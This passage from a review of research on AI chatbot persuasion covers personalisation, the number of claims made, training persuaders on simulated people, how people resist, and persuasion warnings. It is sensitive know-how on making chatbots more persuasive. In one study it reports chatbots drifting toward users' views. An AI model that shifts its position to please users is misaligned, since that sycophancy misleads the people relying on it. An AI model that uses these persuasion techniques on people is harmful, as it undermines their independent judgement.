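In the example with 20 arguments, the chatbot dropped any argument the woman could rebut and tried another. Real chatbots can do this, but they may succeed for other reasons, such as knowing something about the person or supplying more facts than anyone could check in the time available. Researchers have varied most of these factors separately, but seldom in the same experiment.

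### One turn of the conversation

The campaign first writes an instruction, such as to win the reader's support for the housing plan. When the woman opens the chat, a program sends the language model this instruction and anything she has typed, and the model writes a reply. She answers that the school is already full. The program adds her answer to the transcript and sends the whole text back to the model, which writes the next reply. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) set up their chatbots this way in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, sending the model the full transcript before every message.

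The model itself doesn't change between turns. Unless the designers give it other data, it knows only what is in the text.

The instruction matters because a chatbot that adapts to people can end up agreeing with them instead of persuading them. Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond One-Way Influence*, had 266 people either read a fixed statement on a controversial topic or debate the topic with a chatbot. People's opinions barely changed, while the chatbot's position moved towards theirs. Both moved more when the chatbot had personal information about the person. Language models are trained to satisfy their users, which may explain why the chatbots' positions shifted.

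### Conversation against a fixed message

In the 2025 *Levers* experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message, a difference of 2.94 points. This implies that the message moved people about 7.2 points and the conversation about 10.1. The same calculation for GPT-4.5 gives 6.9 and 10.5. For both models, the message had roughly two-thirds of the conversation's effect.

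Argyle and colleagues had found no such advantage. In two experiments with about 1,800 Americans each, GPT-4 argued against people's views on immigration or on teachers' politics in the classroom. It used one of four approaches:

- a single generic message
- a single message tailored to the person's background
- a six-turn conversation in which it argued its case
- a six-turn motivational interview

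Most of these approaches moved people between 2.5 and 4 points compared with control groups. The arguing chatbot did no better than the generic message. The interview was often the least effective approach, and on immigration it had no detectable effect.

The two results conflict less than they seem to. A 41% advantage over a 3-point effect would be only 1.2 points. Argyle and colleagues calculate that they could reliably detect differences of about 1.5 points or more, so they could easily have missed an advantage of that size.

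The conversations also differed in length and content. Argyle and colleagues wanted to isolate the effect of taking part in an exchange, so they checked that the core arguments were much the same in every approach. Their treatments lasted a few minutes at most, and they instructed the arguing chatbot to imitate the way ordinary citizens try to persuade each other. In the *Levers* experiments, conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes, and the chatbot could go beyond the content of the 200-word message. Participants in those conversations probably read far more text than people who got the message, so the 3-point gap combines the effects of a responsive persuader and a longer case.

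Other differences may have contributed. Argyle and colleagues chose two of the most divisive topics in American politics, while the British experiments covered hundreds of issues, many of them less heated. GPT-4 was also an older model.

Both teams' results suggest that chatbots don't owe their persuasiveness to a gentle, listening style. The motivational interviewer offered no arguments of its own and persuaded least. In the *Levers* experiments, telling the model to imitate deep canvassing worked less well than telling it to be as persuasive as it could.

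### Knowing who the person is

A chatbot that has information about a person can also adapt before the conversation starts. The best-known evidence that this helps is *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025). In the study, 900 people debated topics such as school uniforms with GPT-4 or another participant, arguing an assigned side. Some opponents saw the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation.

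When GPT-4 had the information, the odds that people ended up agreeing more with their opponent were 81% higher than when they faced a human without it. When GPT-4 didn't have the information, the odds were 22% higher, a difference that could be due to chance. Humans who saw the information did no better than humans who didn't.

The original article also reported that GPT-4 did significantly better with the personal information than without it, but that result came from a calculation error. *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) puts the advantage at 49%, with a 95% confidence interval from −3% to 128%. The experiment still shows that a personalised chatbot beat human opponents, but not that personalisation was the reason.

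Larger experiments suggest the benefit of personalizing messages is small. Hackenburg and colleagues tried three ways of using personal information, from adding it to the model's instructions to training models on it. These methods increased persuasion by 0.43 points on average, and none added more than 1 point in any experiment. Argyle and colleagues found that their tailored message worked about as well as the generic one.

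*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) reports two experiments on appeals for donations. Personalised appeals raised more money than generic ones in only one experiment, but appeals tailored to the wrong kind of person did worse in both. Pooled evidence is too limited to settle whether personalisation helps, because *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) includes only one study that explicitly used it.

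The benefit may be small partly because a conversation makes a profile less necessary. In the *Levers* experiments, the simplest method gave the model the person's initial rating and their written reasons for it. A chatbot without this information could get much the same information from the person's first few replies. Facts such as age and occupation are also a poor guide to someone's objections. The woman's profile might list her as a 45-year-old nurse, but the chatbot couldn't infer from this that she is worried about the school, or that her neighbour has already shown her what is wrong with the rent argument.

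The failure of wrongly tailored appeals suggests that a chatbot that misjudges a person's defences may do worse than one that makes no guess about them. For example, it might guess that someone dislikes pressure when she actually wants better evidence.

### The volume of information

The most successful instruction in the *Levers* experiments told the model to focus on facts and evidence. It moved people 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for the plain instruction to be persuasive. Across the eight instructions tested, each extra checkable claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion. The number of such claims in a conversation explained 44% of the variation in persuasion across all the set-ups tested.

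Those figures are correlations, and a model that makes more claims may also be better in other ways. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested the explanation more directly by slowing the AI down. Its four experiments included 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. Three of the experiments were about British policy issues and compared several leading AI models with human persuaders who had strong reasons to do well.

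The elite debaters had all reached at least the semi-final of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. The AI beat every group:

| Human persuaders | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 4.6 |
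| Professional canvassers | 5.9 |

Among people who, like the woman, opposed the policy at the start, 48% of those who talked to the AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% in the human groups.

The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their own earlier conversations. This coaching didn't reliably make them more persuasive, and the AI still led by 4.1 points.

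The AI normally wrote 294 words per message and replied almost at once, while the coached debaters had averaged 54 words after a wait of about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead disappeared (a difference of 0.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6), and its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12.

The restriction removed two-thirds of the claims but reduced persuasion by only 4.2 points, from about 13.9. Extra claims therefore seem to bring diminishing returns. If the number of claims caused the whole difference, each doubling of claims added about 2.6 points.

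Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, claim density on a logarithmic scale accounted for 89% of the variation in average persuasion, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers no longer detected a difference in persuasiveness between AI and human persuaders.

#### What the volume explanation leaves out

Shorter messages contain fewer claims, but they also leave less room to respond. In 294 words, the chatbot can answer the woman's point about the school and then add figures on rents and parking, while 50 words leave room for only one of these. People who talked to the restricted AI gave ratings about 12 points lower out of 100 for the strength of its arguments and for how much they learned, and about 7 points lower for how well they felt understood. The restricted AI may therefore have been less persuasive partly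 because it was less able to answer people.

The coached debaters' results are also hard to explain by the number of claims alone. Coaching added about 1.6 claims per conversation, an increase of 54%, which implies a total of between four and five. The restricted AI made about 12 and was no more persuasive. The debaters' claims must have been more persuasive on average, perhaps because they chose them better or fitted them to what the other person had just written, but the experiment doesn't show which.

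Good listening doesn't seem to make persuaders more effective. In 71% of the human conversations, persuaders said they had relied mainly on storytelling, appeals to the other person's values, or asking questions and listening, rather than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the ones led by information. The persuaders chose and described their own approach, so this comparison is weaker than a randomised one. But it agrees with the earlier experiment in *Listen for a change*, which randomised how well canvassers listened.

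The researchers also couldn't tell why making more claims is more persuasive. Each claim might add a little, or a long list might make the case look strong. More claims might also raise the chance of including one that a particular person finds convincing. If so, making many claims would substitute for adapting, because a chatbot that makes 37 claims doesn't need to know which ones the woman can rebut.

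A rough calculation shows how this could weaken inoculation. Suppose the woman has an answer to a quarter of the 37 claims and those claims have no effect on her, which leaves about 28. If each doubling of the number of claims adds 2.6 points, losing the other nine reduces the chatbot's effect by about 1 point out of 13.9, a protection rate of 8%. The calculation treats all claims as equally persuasive and assumes that her answers don't make her doubt the rest. If they do, as the early inoculation experiments suggest, she would be better protected.

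The volume of information may also matter less for actions than for opinions. In the fourth experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised donations by 21 pence compared with a control conversation, and professional canvassers raised them by 7 pence. The AI had been told to explain concretely what a donation would achieve, because Hackenburg and colleagues had earlier found that dense information was less effective at getting people to take political action.

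All of these were paid text chats between strangers, and the effects on opinion shrank greatly over the following months. The interface also stopped human persuaders from pasting prepared answers, as real campaigners might.

### Finding out what a person believes

A persuader could use fewer claims if it knew which ones would work. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested whether OpenAI's o3 model could find this out. In the study's game, a persuader tries to get a target to choose a particular one of three policy proposals. The persuader knows everything the proposals would do, while the target knows only some of it and cares about some outcomes more than others. The target chooses the persuader's proposal if the persuader reveals the right two facts, but prefers a different one if the persuader reveals everything.

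The persuader could see what the target knew and valued in one version, but had to ask or work this out in the other. At first, the target was a program that responded only to relevant facts and never gave information unless asked. In a later experiment, the targets were people with their own views. The table shows how often the persuader succeeded.

| Target | o3, informed | o3, uninformed | Humans, informed | Humans, uninformed |
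|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational program | 65% | 6% | 22% | 29% |
| Real people | 94% | 43% | 54% | 37% |

When the target was a program, o3 did no better than chance if it had to find out what the target thought. It revealed about twice as many facts as human persuaders and asked fewer questions. With real people, o3 did at least as well as human persuaders, even though it asked only 0.6 questions per game about what the targets knew or wanted. Real people often volunteer what they care about, and they may respond to a persuasive case that would not have affected the program.

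The jump from 43% to 94% suggests that the right information about a person can help a persuader a great deal, which is relevant to concerns about defence-aware persuaders. But the higher figure comes from only 18 games, and the gain was no longer statistically significant when the researchers relaxed their rules for excluding games.

The result doesn't contradict the small effects of personalisation either. In the game, the persuader learned what the target knew and valued, which decides the outcome. A demographic profile gives only a rough idea of those things. A description of someone's defence might be more informative than a profile, but Moore and colleagues didn't test that. They used the April 2025 version of o3, and later models may be better at asking targets what they know and value.

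A model's internal activity may also contain useful information that doesn't affect its replies. In *How Do LLMs Persuade?*, Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025) used *linear probes*, simple classifiers that look for patterns in this activity. As a small Llama model processed written dialogues, the probes could often detect whether the persuasion was working, and they picked up some signs of the listener's personality. In one dialogue about a charity, the estimated chance of success dropped sharply when the person refused to give. The probes also made mistakes, and one appears to have treated a request for clarification as a sign of disagreeableness. Because the model was processing other speakers' conversations, the experiment doesn't show that a chatbot uses such signals to choose its next argument.

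#### Signals that people don't type

Body sensors could reveal resistance that doesn't show in the transcript. *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 24 people wore a virtual-reality headset and each had four spoken conversations with a chatbot that argued against their views. In half of the conversations, the chatbot received measurements of their heart rate and pupil size. People moved towards its position in 53% of those conversations and in 26% of the others. With the measurements, the average shift was larger by 0.57 points on a 7-point scale, or about 10 points out of 100, though the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 to 18 points out of 100.

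When the chatbot had the measurements, it also had an instruction to infer the person's state and adjust its tone, and it asked fewer questions. Either change might have made it more persuasive even if the measurements were useless, so the result doesn't show that the chatbot could read people's feelings. Sending it someone else's heart rate in some conversations would have tested whether the measurements mattered.

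Two of the more promising results for adapting come from persuaders that wrote very little. Wei and colleagues limited their chatbot to two sentences per message, and GPT-4 wrote only one or two sentences per stage in Salvi and colleagues' debates. This brevity may help explain the results, because choosing the right argument should matter more when there is room for only one.

### Training on simulated people

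Developers can also train a model to adapt, which takes thousands of practice conversations. Simulated people are much cheaper for this than real ones. In PERSUARENA, a training environment by Liu and colleagues, simulated people have hidden kinds of resistance and face situations such as medical decisions and disputes at work. One rule, based on reactance theory, makes them more resistant when the persuader uses commands or repetition. Another makes them permanently immune to any strategy the persuader has used more than twice without progress.

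The researchers call this second rule inoculation, but it resembles boredom with a repeated argument more than it resembles McGuire's treatment. The simulated person hasn't learned a rebuttal beforehand and resists only the strategy the persuader has overused.

The trained persuader got full agreement in 52.5% of test conversations, compared with 25.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5, the best untrained model in the comparison. A version trained without feedback on how the simulated person's beliefs changed during the conversation reached 35.8%. Outright refusals did not become rarer, so the gain came from simulated people who would otherwise have stayed undecided.

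The trained model opened with questions about the person's concerns in about 80% of conversations and only later offered specific plans and asked for a decision. o3 tended to do the opposite in the policy game. The trained model's behavior suggests that even a small model can learn to find out about someone before trying to persuade them, at least when the training rewards it.

The trained persuader also did better than the untrained ones when other language models played the simulated people, but its success rate varied from 45% to 75% depending on which model played them.

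An experiment with simulated people can't measure how common or strong each kind of resistance is among real people, because the designers set both in the simulation. If a simulated person is programmed to calm down when offered a choice, a persuader that learns to offer choices has learned that rule. The experiment therefore can't measure how much reactance or inoculation protects real people, and Liu and colleagues leave open whether the persuader's skill would transfer to real conversations.

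Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence on how far simulations can mislead. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, they asked real people for their opinion after every message from GPT-5 and compared the answers with those of simulated people. A language model rated how human the conversations looked, giving real people an average of 80 out of 100 and ordinary simulated people about 65.

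The researchers' own simulation, which keeps an explicit record of related beliefs, scored 81. That is encouraging, but one language model's rating of another is weak evidence of realism. The choice of simulation also changed which persuaders performed best, which is more worrying for training. PERSUARENA's detailed rules may make its simulated people more realistic than ordinary ones, but its persuader might still have learned tactics that work only in PERSUARENA.

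The real people fell into two groups of similar size. One group's opinions barely changed, while the other's changed a lot early on and then moved partly back. The largest shifts came when the chatbot had heard least from each person, which hints that answering objections was not the main source of persuasion. If it were, opinions would probably have kept shifting as the chatbot learned more about each person. But the opening messages may simply have contained the best arguments.

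### How much comes from adapting

No experiment has separated adapting from volume cleanly, but the two sets of British experiments allow a rough estimate:

| Persuader | Shift (points) | Added by this step |
|---|---|---|
| 200-word fixed message | about 7 | 7 |
| AI conversation at human length and speed | about 9.7 | 2.7 |
| AI conversation at full length and speed | about 13.9 | 4.2 |

The first row comes from the 2025 experiments and the others from the 2026 experiments. The later experiments used newer models and different issues, so the gap of 2.7 points could be off by a point or more in either direction. If these figures are right, a short text accounts for half of the full effect, a conversation at human pace adds about 20%, and greater length and speed add about 30%.

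The middle step adds both adaptation to what people say and some extra text, since six messages of 55 words make 330 words instead of 200. Argyle and colleagues found no benefit from conversation when the arguments were similar throughout, which also suggests that adapting adds little by itself. Adapting may account for some of the last step, because longer messages leave more room to answer people. Adapting to resistance probably accounts for less than a fifth of the effect on unprepared people, and the volume of text for more than a fifth.

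A 2025 result suggests that adapting accounts for some of AI's persuasive effect. Hackenburg and colleagues had a second model choose, from several drafts of each reply, the one it expected to shift the person's opinion most, given the conversation so far. This made open-source models 2.32 points more persuasive but added only 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.30 points per claim, the added claims explain about 0.35 points of the gain. The rest came from better replies, though these may have been more persuasive to everyone rather than better suited to the person. The leading commercial models gained only 0.63 points.

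A *yoked* experiment could settle the question. One group would talk to a chatbot that responds to what they say. People in a second group would also type messages, but each would receive the replies the chatbot had written for someone in the first group. Both groups would get the same number of claims, but only the first would get answers to their own objections.

Researchers should test adaptation on prepared people as well as unprepared ones. In the example with 20 arguments, switching arguments gained the chatbot 2 points when the woman had five answers ready, but nothing when she had no defence, because every argument worked anyway. The experiments in this section tested people without a defence, whom adapting is least likely to help persuade, so its small contribution there may be a poor guide to how much it helps against someone who has prepared.

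## How people resist chatbots, or fail to

People have objections even when nobody has prepared them to resist persuasion. The woman in the housing example worried about the school and the parking before any campaign contacted her, and most participants in chatbot experiments arrive with some reasons for their views. Those reasons protect people only if they come to mind during the conversation, and people may try less hard to recall them when talking to a machine.

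### Arguing less with a machine

*From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes a series of experiments in which people discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or evening. Some believed they were chatting with an AI and others with a fellow participant, but a language model wrote all the replies, with instructions to argue against each person's initial view.

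People who thought they were talking to an AI argued less and were more easily persuaded. Their messages contained less open disagreement, fewer negations, fewer words such as "but" and "however", and fewer reasons for their own position.

Tomaino and S. Jung attribute people's reluctance to argue with AI to a common belief that its mind can't be changed. In pilot studies, people rated AI as less persuadable than humans, and many explained that it can't really hold an opinion or that its position is hard-coded. Changing someone's mind is satisfying, so people argue with a person they might win over but don't bother with a machine that seems fixed. Arguing also strengthens people's own views by making them come up with supporting reasons, a benefit they miss when they don't argue.

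To test this explanation, the researchers told people that the AI could be persuaded. People then argued with it more, and Tomaino reports that its advantage over the supposed human shrank. The same happened when the researchers gave people the goal of persuading their partner. When people got a message they couldn't answer, the AI lost its advantage.

The AI label did not make the one-way leaflet more persuasive, which suggests that typing out an argument matters. Readers can object silently to a leaflet, so if people simply thought of fewer objections to anything a machine wrote, the label should have had an effect there too. The instruction to persuade the partner is harder to interpret, because someone trying to win may also pay less attention to the other side.

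Tomaino reports the direction of these effects but not their size, so we can't calculate a protection rate from them. Most people don't care much about when to exercise, and they may argue harder with a machine about something that matters more to them, such as their children's school.

### When the label made no difference, or the opposite one

Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found that GPT-4o was no more persuasive when people thought it was an AI than when the researchers told them it was an "expert". It argued with 955 people against a belief each of them had named, either a conspiracy theory or another claim that most experts reject.

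After two rounds of conversation, confidence in conspiracy theories had fallen by about 10 points out of 100, and confidence in the other beliefs by about 5. Telling people they were talking to an AI made no detectable difference. People used a narrower vocabulary when told this, but Boissin and colleagues found no significant difference in how often they used words that connect the parts of an argument.

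Calling the AI an "expert" did not disguise it very well. When asked at the end, 45% of the group told this clearly described their partner as human, 21% suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. If believing in a human partner changed persuasion by 4 points, and between 45% and 79% of the group believed it, the measured difference would be only 1.8 to 3.2 points. The researchers still found no difference when they left out the people who suspected an AI, but that doesn't rule out a small one.

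Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, found that a chatbot was more persuasive when participants thought it was human. The 554 participants were British and American adults who disliked the COVID-19 vaccine and believed a conspiracy theory. One group debated the theory with an AI, another thought they were debating a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker, and a control group chatted about the fire service. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the replies in every group, with the same instructions for both debate groups.

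Confidence in the conspiracy theory fell by 7.1 points with the AI label and by about 12.9 points with the human label. It rose by 0.8 points in the control group.

That gap of 5.9 points may be too large. The researchers excluded 87 people from the human group, about a third of its members who finished the study, because they doubted that their partner was human. Nobody in the AI group was told anything false about their partner, so the exclusions may have left the human group more trusting than the AI group. The gap would be 4.0 points if the excluded people had changed their minds as much as the AI group did, and 1.7 points if they hadn't changed their minds at all.

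| | Supposed human | Topic | More persuasive label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomaino | Fellow participant | Matters of opinion | AI |
| Boissin and colleagues | "Expert" | Conspiracy theories and other unsupported beliefs | No difference found |
| Ballot and colleagues | Student, journalist or trainee social worker | COVID-19 conspiracy theories | Human |

The studies may disagree partly because they used different supposed humans. People may hope to win an argument with a fellow participant, who is their equal, but an expert might seem about as hard to persuade as a machine. If so, Tomaino's explanation would predict little difference in the experiment by Boissin and colleagues.

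The human label did better than the AI label with vaccine sceptics. They saw the supposed AI as less neutral than the supposed human (*d* = −0.52), and this accounted statistically for much of the gap in persuasion. They also felt that the supposed AI threatened their freedom more (*d* = 0.26), which is a sign of reactance, but there was no clear evidence that this made it less persuasive. Ballot and colleagues suggest that people are warier of AI on health topics, and that attitudes towards chatbots have soured since the earlier study.

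It is also easier to argue back on some topics than on others. On exercise, anyone can draw on their own experience for reasons as good as the chatbot's. A believer in a conspiracy theory may have no answer to the chatbot's evidence, whoever seems to be presenting it. People in both conspiracy studies had also described their belief before the conversation, so they had all rehearsed some of their case, whichever label they saw.

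The studies also differ in what they measured. Tomaino and Jung looked at what people typed, while Ballot and colleagues asked people afterwards what they had thought. Their participants reported slightly more counterarguing with the AI label, though the difference could be chance (*p* = .06). People might think of just as many objections when talking to an AI but type fewer of them.

In an interview with Dolan (2025, *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*), Boissin said that the label was not a limiting factor in that setting, but didn't claim that labels never matter. Like exercise, the housing plan is a matter of opinion, but the woman cares about it more, as the vaccine sceptics cared about their topic. We can't tell from these experiments which label would persuade her more.

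### Dismissing the machine itself

Some people resist a chatbot without answering its arguments. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), GPT-4 Turbo debated 2,190 believers in conspiracy theories, and their belief fell by about 20%. Pete Brown, Claire Wardle and David Scales later read the transcripts of this chatbot, known as DebunkBot, to see how people had resisted it, and found that resistance played a central role among those most invested in a theory.

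*A Research Agenda for Studying LLM‐Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation* (Wardle, Brown and Scales, 2026) quotes some of these people. One told the chatbot that it couldn't see nuance and believed anything written down. Another complained that it saw "everything as sunshine and rainbows", and a third didn't accept official government sources as proof of transparency. Some argued that liberals program all AI chatbots.

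The researchers call some of this *negative anthropomorphism*, which means attributing human failings such as gullibility to a machine and dismissing its arguments because of them. Most earlier research had looked at the opposite, where people trust a machine more because it seems human.

These objections apply more widely than the woman's point about the school, which the chatbot can answer with a funding scheme. If she decides that it uncritically repeats whatever officials publish, she has a reason to doubt every official figure it gives her. In the earlier example with 20 arguments, this is like weakening all 20 instead of answering five. A responsive chatbot could still look for sources she trusts, but it would have to change its evidence as well as its topic.

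One participant told DebunkBot to "take a hike", even though it often used gentle techniques from motivational interviewing, such as open questions and reflective listening. Its instructions didn't mention these techniques.

Another wrote, "I can't argue with a computer." This sounds like the belief that Tomaino and Jung found in their pilot studies, but it came from someone the chatbot had failed to convince. People who see no point in arguing with a chatbot may therefore listen to it, as Tomaino describes, or dismiss it, and their response may depend on how much the belief being challenged matters to them.

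Wardle and colleagues give examples rather than counts, so we can't tell how common each objection was. We also don't know whether the objections caused the resistance. People who had already decided not to change their minds may have looked for a reason afterwards, and some people who were persuaded may also have called the chatbot naive. In this setting, successful resistance usually meant keeping a false belief.

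### Did anyone move the other way?

A chatbot that provokes enough resistance might push people further from its position. Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025) report such a backfire effect in *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*. They randomly assigned 336 Americans to chatbots that argued for lower defence spending, argued for higher defence spending, or stayed neutral. Both persuasive chatbots appealed to financial prudence. People rated their preferred level of spending on an 8-point scale before and after a conversation of at least six exchanges.

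The researchers report that a third of conservatives resisted the chatbot that argued for cuts, and over half of liberals resisted the one that argued for increases. Some people will change their rating even when nobody is trying to persuade them, so we can check whether this was backfire by comparing them with people who talked to a neutral chatbot. In the table, "away" means opposite to the persuasive chatbot's argument, and the neutral columns show how many people in the same political group moved in that direction after a neutral chat.

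| Group and persuasive chatbot | Away: persuasive | Away: neutral | Towards: persuasive | Towards: neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservatives, arguing for cuts | 34% | 26% | 23% | 17% |
| Liberals, arguing for increases | 11% | 13% | 37% | 13% |

Among conservatives, 12 of 35 moved away from the persuasive chatbot's position, compared with 9 of 35 after a neutral chat. A difference of three people could easily be chance. Wise and colleagues also say that eight of those 12 chose lower defence spending and wanted more money for areas such as healthcare, which doesn't sound like a hardening of their existing views.

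Liberals were slightly less likely to move away from the persuasive chatbot than from the neutral one. The persuasive chatbot also made them less likely to keep the same rating. Just over half (32 of 62) did so, compared with 74% after a neutral chat.

We should also compare the average changes with the neutral group's, which was a fall of 0.25 points. People who heard the case for higher spending raised their rating by 0.18 points on average, so that chatbot's effect relative to the neutral group was 0.43 points, or about 6 points on a 0–100 scale. The case for cuts lowered ratings by only 0.19 points more than the neutral chat did, and that difference could be due to chance.

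Some people's views could still have hardened without the ratings showing it. People who already wanted the minimum couldn't go any lower, and others may have become more certain without changing their answer. One liberal kept the same rating but wrote that the discussion had "crystalized my thinking". The researchers read people's explanations and counted such cases as backfire, finding none in the neutral group. But a neutral chatbot gives people no position to react against, so this count doesn't show how many would have sounded more certain after any discussion of the subject.

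In one case, the chatbot seems to have backfired by giving a participant a new argument. It suggested that savings from the military budget could help pay for border security. The participant then focused on illegal immigration as the bigger problem and ended up supporting higher defence spending. Chatbots that adapt to what people care about can also backfire in this way.

In two experiments with 1,035 American adults, Hruschka and Appel (2026) compared an unrelated conversation with chatbots that argued against people's views on highly polarised topics, such as gun regulation and aid to Ukraine. One chatbot argued firmly and directly, while another asked questions and showed more acceptance. People who heard counterarguments ended up with less extreme views than the control group. The counterarguments therefore did not backfire on average, although a minority may have become more extreme.

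To find that minority, researchers need to know how much ratings vary without persuasion. In Ballot and colleagues' control group, which talked about the fire service, changes in confidence had a standard deviation of nearly 6 points on a 100-point scale. Someone who moves 5 points away from a chatbot's position may therefore just have answered a little differently the second time. Backfire would show up as more people moving away than in a control group, and the evidence would be stronger if certainty also rose. None of these experiments clearly shows that.

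### What unused objections mean for inoculation

Inoculation gives people answers, but they have to think of them when they need them. In the earlier example, the woman always used her answers to five of the 20 arguments, and each argument she couldn't answer moved her 2 points. Her protection now depends on what she does with those answers:

| What happens | Shift from the chatbot |
|---|---|
| She doesn't think of her answers | 8 |
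| She thinks of them but doesn't type them | 6 |
| She types them, and the chatbot switches arguments | 8 |
| She types them, and arguing also weakens every other argument by a quarter | 6 |

The second row assumes that the chatbot stops after four arguments because it hasn't detected that one of them failed. Keeping quiet can therefore help her, as long as she remembers why that argument is wrong. In this example, typing out her reason is better for her only if doing so strengthens her view enough to weaken the remaining arguments by more than a quarter.

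Tomaino's results suggest that arguing strengthens people's views, but don't show by how much. These results are worrying for inoculation if people who type fewer objections to an AI also think of fewer, but less so if they make the same objections silently. Speed may also matter. Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the AI's advantage over expert humans to giving people more information faster, and that pace leaves them less time to remember a rebuttal.

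An inoculation lesson could, for example, tell people to try to change the chatbot's mind. It can do this without falsely claiming that the chatbot is open to persuasion. Jiang and colleagues found that some chatbots shift towards the user's view, but a campaign's chatbot has instructions not to. Warnings and disclosures can also make people argue more, without teaching them any counterarguments.

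Encouraging people to argue with a chatbot is risky when it argues better than they do. The older experiments on failed resistance suggest that doing badly in an argument can leave people less certain of their own view. The woman might win the exchange about rents, lose the next three, and end up less confident than if she had kept quiet.

Tomaino and Jung didn't inoculate anyone, and the inoculation studies described earlier didn't vary whether people thought it was worth arguing. Researchers could combine the two by giving half of an inoculated group the goal of persuading the chatbot, then comparing the objections participants typed with the ones they remembered thinking of. If inoculation protected only the people with that goal, the problem would be getting people to use the answers they had learned, and teaching them more answers wouldn't solve it.

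## Warnings and disclosures tested against chatbots

A warning is much easier to prepare than an inoculation lesson because it doesn't teach people how to answer specific arguments, so nobody has to predict which ones a chatbot will use. In the largest recent experiments, a short notice about persuasion before the conversation roughly halved a chatbot's effect on political opinions, while a notice that only identified the chatbot as an AI made no difference.

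### Why a warning should help

In Friestad and Wright's persuasion knowledge model, as Wei and colleagues summarise it, people who recognise a tactic reinterpret the whole attempt to influence them. If the woman in the housing example thinks the chatbot is an information service, its question about her worries seems considerate, but it looks like a search for her weak spot once she knows that a campaign built the chatbot to win her over. A warning should cause this reinterpretation only if it gives people new information. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite work on sponsored Facebook posts to argue that disclosures add little when the intent to persuade is obvious.

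In two 1977 experiments by Richard Petty and John Cacioppo, people learned the topic and position of a message before it arrived and wrote down their thoughts while they waited. Many of these thoughts opposed the message or supported their own view. After the message, they were further from its position than people who had received neither warning nor message. Wood and Quinn calculate a gap of about three-quarters of a standard deviation in each experiment, which means a protection rate above 100%. But the experiments were small (120 and 45 people in this comparison), and writing down thoughts may have protected people as much as the warning did.

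Wood and Quinn pooled the experiments that measured opinions after both the warning and the message. Negative figures mean warned people were less persuaded.

| Experiments | Number | Effect of the warning (*d*) |
|---|---|---|
| Main comparison with unwarned people | 17 | −0.38 |
| Topic mattered to people's own lives | 6 | −0.92 |
| Topic mattered less | 6 | −0.01 |
| Unrelated task between warning and message | 3 | 0.20 |

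Warnings worked when people had a reason to think about the topic and were able to do so. The warning had no reliable effect in the three experiments with an unrelated task.

Warned people still moved towards the message, by 0.21 standard deviations compared with people who received neither warning nor message. The warning reduced the shift by 0.38, so the shift without a warning was 0.59 and the protection rate was about 64%. The rate is approximate because the averages of 0.21 and 0.38 come from sets of experiments that only partly overlap. All the experiments used fixed messages.

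Warning people that someone intends to persuade them worked about as well as telling them only the topic and position (−0.45 and −0.42). This doesn't fit reactance very well, because if people resisted out of a sense that their freedom was under threat, the warning of intent should have worked better. Wood and Quinn conclude that warned people mainly think more critically, although few of the experiments measured motives directly.

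Before the message arrived, warnings often moved people *towards* the position they expected to hear (*d* = 0.37 across 20 experiments), especially if they expected an expert. Wood and Quinn suggest that agreeing early spares people from feeling gullible later. The shift disappeared when the researchers cancelled the message. Measuring opinions between the warning and the chat could therefore give a misleading baseline. The recent chatbot experiments avoid this by measuring opinions before the warning.

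People may also believe a warning but assume it applies only to others. Brad Sagarin and colleagues (2002) taught students to distinguish advertisements that featured real experts from ones that used authority dishonestly. The lesson protected students best when the researchers first showed them that a dishonest advertisement had fooled them personally. Telling students that they were vulnerable worked less well. A notice on a chatbot can only tell people that they are vulnerable, so it should have the same weakness.

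### A general warning about AI

Orchinik and Rand tested a written warning in two experiments with 3,208 Americans. The warning said that language models can sound confident without being accurate, that someone can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that the models "may present information in a biased or selective way". The control group read no warning.

The first experiment was about denser housing, as in the running example. GPT-4.1 argued against the views of 1,992 people, using facts with some and emotional appeals with others. The outcome was the average of four ratings and a choice between an anti-gentrification charity and one that promotes mixed-use development. The warning reduced the chatbot's effect by 1.81 points out of 100 (95% confidence interval 0.74 to 2.89).

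In the second experiment, 1,216 people each discussed one of 15 issues, such as the death penalty or the minimum wage, with Grok 4.5. One group read the general warning, and another read a warning that also said which side the chatbot would take. The general warning reduced attitude change by 3.23 points, just short of statistical significance (*p* = .053), and the more specific warning reduced it by 3.50 points. Naming the chatbot's side had no detectable added benefit, but each estimate has a margin of error of more than 3 points, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest one.

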